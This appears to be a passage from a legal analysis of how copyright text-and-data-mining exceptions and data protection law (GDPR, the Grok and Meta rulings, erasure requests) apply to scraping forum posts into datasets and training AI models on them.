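A platform's reservation could be valid for any of three reasons. The platform may have its own database right and reserve that. Users may have authorised it to reserve their rights, either expressly or by accepting terms under which it controls access. Or the term "rightholder" may include a non-exclusive licensee. The third reason is the weakest, because a non-exclusive licensee normally has no power to stop anyone from copying.

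The Hamburg trial court's remark supports the second reason. But an agency sells licences for its photographers, so both want to keep unpaid copies off the market, whereas a forum's interests can conflict with its users'. Some users would be glad to have their posts mined, and Stack Overflow's users have already given the public a licence that the company can't withdraw by adding a line to robots.txt. Where a user has given no such licence, a court would probably accept the platform's reservation, since otherwise hardly anyone who posts on a platform could effectively reserve their rights. A forum that wants to be sure should have users authorise it, in its terms, to reserve their rights.

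A reservation is a one-sided statement, so it doesn't depend on a contract. If Ben never saw the forum's terms, he may not have agreed to them, but they could still take Ana's report out of the Article 4 exception. This makes a reservation more useful to European platforms than a contractual ban. But Ana, not the platform, would still hold the claim against Ben for copying her report.

### Whether plain language is machine-readable

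For works published online, Article 4 gives machine-readable means as an example of a suitable reservation. Recital 18, in the directive's explanatory introduction, treats them as the only appropriate means, but it counts "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among them, as Slaughter and May quote it. Terms are normally written in ordinary sentences, so the recital can support either side of a dispute over whether such terms are a suitable reservation.

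Courts have disagreed about this. In October 2025 a Danish commercial court accepted a reservation in the privacy policy of BoligPortal, a property website, and the Eastern High Court then rejected it. The High Court required a reservation that an automated system could act on by leaving the content alone. A robots.txt file is not always enough either. In *HowardsHome*, an Amsterdam court found a publisher's file ineffective because it blocked only certain well-known AI crawlers by name. Such a list would not include Ben's home-made scraper.

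The Hamburg appeal judgment depends on what software could do in 2021. Language models can now detect whether a page of terms forbids mining, so a court might decide differently about a scrape in 2026. A crawler that visits millions of sites would still have to find the right page on each and interpret it correctly, which makes a standard signal more practical. Ben has less of an excuse, because he chose one forum and could have read its terms in a few minutes. But Article 4 does not make the test easier to meet against someone who targets a single site.

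The European Commission opened a consultation on opt-out methods in December 2025. Until it decides on a list of these methods, a platform should put its reservation of rights in robots.txt for all crawlers, repeat it in the pages' metadata and state it in its terms.

### Company C and the copy it got from Ben

C faces a further difficulty under Article 4 because it never visited the forum. It found the posts in Ben's dataset, which carries a CC BY label and no reservation, so C could argue that nobody reserved anything there. Ana would answer that Article 4 depends on whether the rightholder has reserved the use of the *work*, and that a stranger can't cancel her reservation by copying the text without it.

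She also has an argument that does not depend on anyone having made a reservation. The exception covers only lawfully accessible works, and Ben published hers unlawfully. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the CJEU held that the private copying exception does not cover copies made from unlawful sources. The court has not applied that rule to mining, but the reasoning fits. A company that relies on Article 4 would do better to collect the posts directly from the forum.

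Some scholars doubt that Article 4 covers generative AI. A study for the European Parliament concluded that it doesn't, because the exceptions were meant for finding patterns in data, not for producing new content. The EU's AI Act supports the opposite view, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4. The duty applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, so C can't avoid it by training in Virginia. The AI Office enforces it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but Ana receives none of that money.

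The CJEU could answer the question in *Like Company v. Google*, the Hungarian publisher's case over Gemini. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it. Slaughter and May expected a judgment in late 2026 or early 2027, and the Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The judgment will leave the question open if the Court follows Advocate General Szpunar's advice.

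Article 4 would not cover everything C does in any case. A Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the exception did not extend to song lyrics that the model had stored in a form it could reproduce. A model is unlikely to store a short forum post this way if the post appears only once in the training data, but the risk is higher for a joke or code snippet that users have reposted thousands of times.

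### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contract terms that try to prevent this are unenforceable. Passing the copy to someone else without the copyright owner's permission is infringement, so a researcher could analyse posts for a non-commercial study but not publish the copied posts without permission.

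The British government had planned to add a broad exception with an opt-out, but most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation opposed the idea. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) states that this is no longer the preferred option. The government wants more evidence before it changes the law, so section 29A remains unchanged and C needs a licence to train a commercial model in Britain.

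Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is much broader. It allows people to use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, such as data analysis. "In any way" includes handing over copies, so Japan is the only country compared here whose mining exception could cover a published dataset. If Ben also offers the posts for people to read, the article doesn't cover that second purpose. The use also must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

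Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The forum sells its posts for that purpose, but it does not own the copyright in Ana's posts. It could object in its own right only if it had selected or organised the posts creatively enough to hold copyright in the database. The platform's fees raise the same problem under American law.

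Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits commercial data mining and has no opt-out. Section 187 voids contract terms that restrict it. Whoever does the mining needs lawful access, and the Act gives getting round a paywall as an example of access that isn't lawful. Breaching a database's terms of use can also make access unlawful, unless section 187 voids those terms. A forum in Singapore therefore can't defeat the exception with a general ban on scraping, but it can still put its posts behind a paywall.

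Singapore, however, lets someone who copies works for analysis supply the copies to others only to verify results or for joint research. But it is unusually generous to a developer in C's position, who may use an infringing copy if it did not know that the copy infringed. If the copy came from a flagrant piracy site, C must also have had no reason to know that the site was one. So the CC BY label, which gives C no defence in the United States or France, could be decisive in Singapore.

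The table assumes that Ben scraped public pages and published the posts for anyone to download, and that C trained a commercial model on his dataset in the country concerned.

| Rule | Commercial use | Sharing copies | Opt-out | Can terms of service override it? | Ben | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, fair use | possible | rarely fair if the copies are complete | none | disputed, because of preemption | probably infringes | probably fair for a general model |
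| EU, Article 3 | research bodies only | not covered | none | no | not covered | not covered |
| EU, Article 4 | yes | not covered | yes | yes | not covered | doubtful, because of the source |
| UK, section 29A | no | infringes | none | no | not covered | not covered |
| Japan, article 30-4 | yes | yes, for analysis | none | unsettled | possibly covered | probably covered |
| Singapore, section 244 | yes | only for verification or joint research | none | no, under section 187 | not covered | covered if it didn't know of the infringement |

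Even where its terms can't override an exception, a platform may still protect its servers. Article 3 lets rightholders take measures to keep their networks and databases secure, as long as those measures go no further than necessary. For example, a forum could limit how many requests a university makes per minute, but could not use its terms to ban the university's mining altogether.

C can choose where to train, and may pick Japan or Singapore for that reason. Ben has less control over which law applies, because he publishes the posts and people in other countries can download them. If he publishes from Tokyo under article 30-4 and people in Lyon download the posts, Ana can ask a French court to apply French law to what he made available in France, and French law has no exception for publishing them.

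## Why a copyright licence does not settle the use of personal data

Copyright in a post belongs to its author, but data protection law protects everyone the post is about. Suppose Ana posts her report under a username she also uses elsewhere, with a photograph that shows her face, and mentions that her friend Léa turned back because of asthma. Even if Ben had copyright permission for all of it, Ana could complain that he had published her personal data. So could Léa, who never joined the forum or licensed anything.

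The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It applies to public posts too, as Oh and colleagues stress. Removing usernames may not make posts anonymous, because a reader can find the author by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Collecting posts, training on them and publishing them all count as processing. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is a controller and needs a legal basis for the processing. The forum, Ben and Company C are all controllers, and none of them can pass on its legal basis the way a licensee can grant a sublicence.

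### Accepting a licence is not consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed. A company that asks for it in a document about other matters must keep the request clearly separate from them, and the person can withdraw consent at any time. A licence clause in the terms of service meets few of these requirements, and an "irrevocable" licence contradicts the right to withdraw. Users also rarely read such terms. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research that called uninformed acceptance of them "The biggest lie on the Internet".

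A platform can also process data when its contract with the user makes this necessary. A forum has to store Ana's report to show it to other hikers, but it doesn't have to build a chatbot. For training, companies therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which involves three steps:

1. The controller or a third party has a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
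3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

### Grok and the European Board's opinion

X's European company is based in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising it. In August 2024 the Commission asked the High Court in Dublin for urgent orders to stop X training its Grok AI on European users' public posts. The judge noted that X had not introduced safeguards until months after the training began, and had not introduced them for all users at once. X denied breaking the law and called the proposed orders "draconian", according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

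X first suspended its use of posts processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September it gave a permanent undertaking to delete the posts and not process them, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. As The Irish Times describes it, the undertaking covers the posts and doesn't mention any model already trained on them. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into the training.

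On the day the case ended, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training but required regulators to go through the three steps in each case. What people could expect depends partly on whether their posts were public, where the developer got the posts and what relationship it had with those people.

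The Board also said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete data or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

### Meta's training in the Cologne court

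In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from 27 May. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an injunction, but the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused it on 23 May. The court also rejected an argument under the EU's Digital Markets Act, because Meta was not linking the same person's data across the two services.

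The court accepted that Meta's commercial interest in an assistant adapted to regional habits met the first step of the legitimate-interest test, because the interest was specific enough and Meta was about to start pursuing it. The consumer organisation disputed necessity, proposing that Meta use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's interactions with its AI features. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. Meta had to prove necessity, but because the proceedings were urgent, it only had to show that this was more likely than not.

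The third step was harder for Meta. The court held that users could expect such training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had announced for an earlier, postponed plan. Training a standalone model went well beyond the product improvements users might have expected before then. Meta could still use older posts because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and because Meta removed some identifying details.

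People mentioned in someone else's post had no such control. The court acknowledged this but thought the harm to them would be small, partly because a detail that appears only once in the training data is unlikely to reappear in a model's answers.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects unless an exception applies. The CJEU held in 2023 that a single sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under this prohibition. Meta could use the exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. But if Ana posts about Léa's asthma, that exception doesn't apply, because only Léa can give up her own protection.

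For people like Léa, the Cologne court borrowed a rule the CJEU had developed for search engines, under which the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only once the person asks for removal. It reasoned that reading the ban literally would make large-scale training impossible in the EU, although the AI Act assumes that such training happens. This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link after a complaint, whereas the court itself conceded that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. The CJEU has also held that the ban applies even to a company that isn't looking for sensitive information.

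The Cologne court said it might have to refer the question to the CJEU in full proceedings. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. At the hearing, Hamburg's commissioner largely agreed with the court, but thought users could expect the training only from 27 May 2025.

The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the judgment is final, but it followed only a summary examination. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), sees important guidance in it for any company that wants to train on customer data. However, Meta's plan was limited to public posts in adults' *active* accounts, so the ruling offers little guidance on a report that Ana left on a forum in 2012 and never returned to.

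### Why Ben's case is harder

| | Meta's plan | Ben's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the authors | they had accounts with Meta | none |
| Notice | emails and messages in the apps | none |
| Chance to object | before training began | only after finding the dataset |
| Identifying details | partly removed | left in |
| Who receives the posts | Meta | anyone who downloads them |

Ben probably has a legitimate interest if he wants to support research or open models. Third parties' interests count too, so he can point to the researchers who need data. Necessity is harder to show, because he could remove names and faces or give access only to researchers who apply. He has a better reason to keep the names on Stack Overflow answers, because the Creative Commons licence requires credit, but that reason no longer applies if an author asks him to remove her name.

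The balance of interests favours Ana. The Cologne court remarked that scraping would be considerably more intrusive than Meta's plan, because Meta's safeguards wouldn't apply. It also refused to judge what people should expect by the AI industry's practice of scraping. The court did not decide whether people had to expect scraping after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Someone who expects a company to train on her posts may still not expect a stranger to republish them.

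France's regulator, the CNIL, took a similar view of Clearview AI, which had scraped photographs for a facial recognition service. It fined the company €20 million in 2022 after finding that people who put photographs online could not reasonably expect this use. Ben's dataset is less intrusive than a face search engine, but he would also have trouble showing that people could reasonably expect his use of their posts. In guidance published in June 2025, the CNIL told developers not to scrape sites that clearly object through robots.txt or similar measures. Ignoring the forum's robots.txt file could therefore count against Ben under the GDPR, although it isn't circumvention under the DMCA.

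Because Ben didn't get the data from Ana, he also has to tell her what he holds and why, normally within a month. A CC BY label doesn't give her that information. He can avoid contacting everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but he must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

The sentence about Léa is a particular problem because anyone who opens Ben's file can read it. The Cologne court accepted similar risks partly because a model would probably not reproduce such a detail. Ben's position would be even worse if he had chosen a forum about asthma, since he could hardly call the health data incidental.

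If Ben worked at a university, he might rely on its public research task instead of legitimate interests, and the GDPR gives research more freedom over, for example, how long to keep data. Oh and colleagues argue that in practice he would have to assess the risks in writing before collecting anything. Those rules would make a restricted archive easier to justify than an open download.

Company C's case falls between the other two. The company doesn't publish the posts, but it has no relationship with Ana and gave her no chance to object. It should also have checked whether Ben had collected the posts in an obviously unlawful way.

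The GDPR may not apply to everyone who handles these posts. It generally applies to controllers based outside the EU only when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so Oh and colleagues go too far in treating it as covering almost all research on global platforms. It would probably apply to a company that sells a chatbot in France, but it might not apply to a hobbyist in Tokyo who uploads a dataset. A hobbyist in Lyon who did the same could not rely on the exemption for purely personal activities, because the CJEU held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing to the whole internet is not one.

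### The proposal to ease AI training

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. Its new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People would keep their right to object.

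The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the third step of the test, because that step is part of Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to Article 6 better, but noyb has reason to worry that courts would take the new article as a signal to favour developers.

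For sensitive data, the Council would allow only incidental remnants in training data. A company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of its model's answers and away from third parties. Ben could hardly keep the data away from third parties, because publishing a dataset gives it to them. It is also unclear whether publishing a dataset counts as developing AI.

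None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the Parliament's political groups were still far from agreement in early October.

### Public posts under American privacy law

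The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. About twenty states have broad privacy statutes, but these largely exempt publicly available information. California's exemption includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. Virginia's exemption is similar but doesn't cover information that the person restricted to a specific audience. These laws may therefore protect a post in a closed group but not Ana's public report.

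These statutes probably would not apply to Ben anyway, because they mostly cover businesses above a certain size. California's right to deletion is also limited to information that a business collected from the person, and Company C got Ana's report from Ben.

Faces are the main exception. Illinois requires consent before a company collects scans of someone's face geometry. Illinois residents sued IBM after it built a facial recognition dataset from public Flickr photos, and a federal judge let the case continue in 2020. Microsoft, which had downloaded the same dataset, won a related case in Seattle in 2022 because its conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. Ben's photograph of Ana isn't a face scan, but someone who uses his dataset to scan her face could be liable.

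### Ana asks for her report back

Suppose Ana deletes her report and asks the forum, Ben and Company C to erase it, and the GDPR applies to all three. Each normally has a month to answer. Each must erase her data if they processed it unlawfully, or if she objects and they have no overriding reason to keep processing it.

The forum has to remove the public page and all its stored copies, including any it keeps for training. A perpetual copyright licence does not let the forum refuse her erasure request. But the right to erasure covers only personal data. If the forum removed her name and photograph and nobody could trace the text back to her, the GDPR would let it keep the report, and its right to use the text would depend on the licence clause. In practice, old copies elsewhere on the web may make the text easy to trace back to her.

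The forum must also tell companies that received her report from it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Because it made the report public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who hold copies, including Ben if it knows about his dataset. A stronger duty may apply to the sentence about Léa. In *Russmedia* (2025), the CJEU held that an online marketplace must take measures to prevent others from copying advertisements containing sensitive data. Whether forums have the same duty for ordinary posts is unsettled.

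Ben has to delete the report from his own files and publish a new version of the dataset without it. He should also remove the older versions, which dataset-sharing sites often keep available. He could refuse if erasing her report would seriously impair research, but losing one post out of thousands hardly would. If he knows who downloaded the dataset, he must pass on her request. If he doesn't, he can post a notice listing the deleted entries, though he can't make anyone act on it.

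Company C has to delete Ana's report from its training data and leave it out of future training. Its obligations for a finished model depend on whether the model still contains her personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, so a request for erasure could not apply to the model itself. The Board's later opinion requires an assessment of each model. Ana's one report has probably left nothing in the model that anyone could extract, but her username might be extractable if it appears in thousands of posts.

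If the model does contain her data, C could retrain it without the report, try to remove the information through machine unlearning, or filter it out of the model's answers. Retraining is the most reliable option but expensive for one post. A filter is much cheaper but leaves the data in the model, so it is doubtful whether it counts as erasure. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. In the Cologne case, Meta promised only to leave deleted data out of future training, and the court thought the information would then fade. The CJEU has not yet decided whether that is enough.
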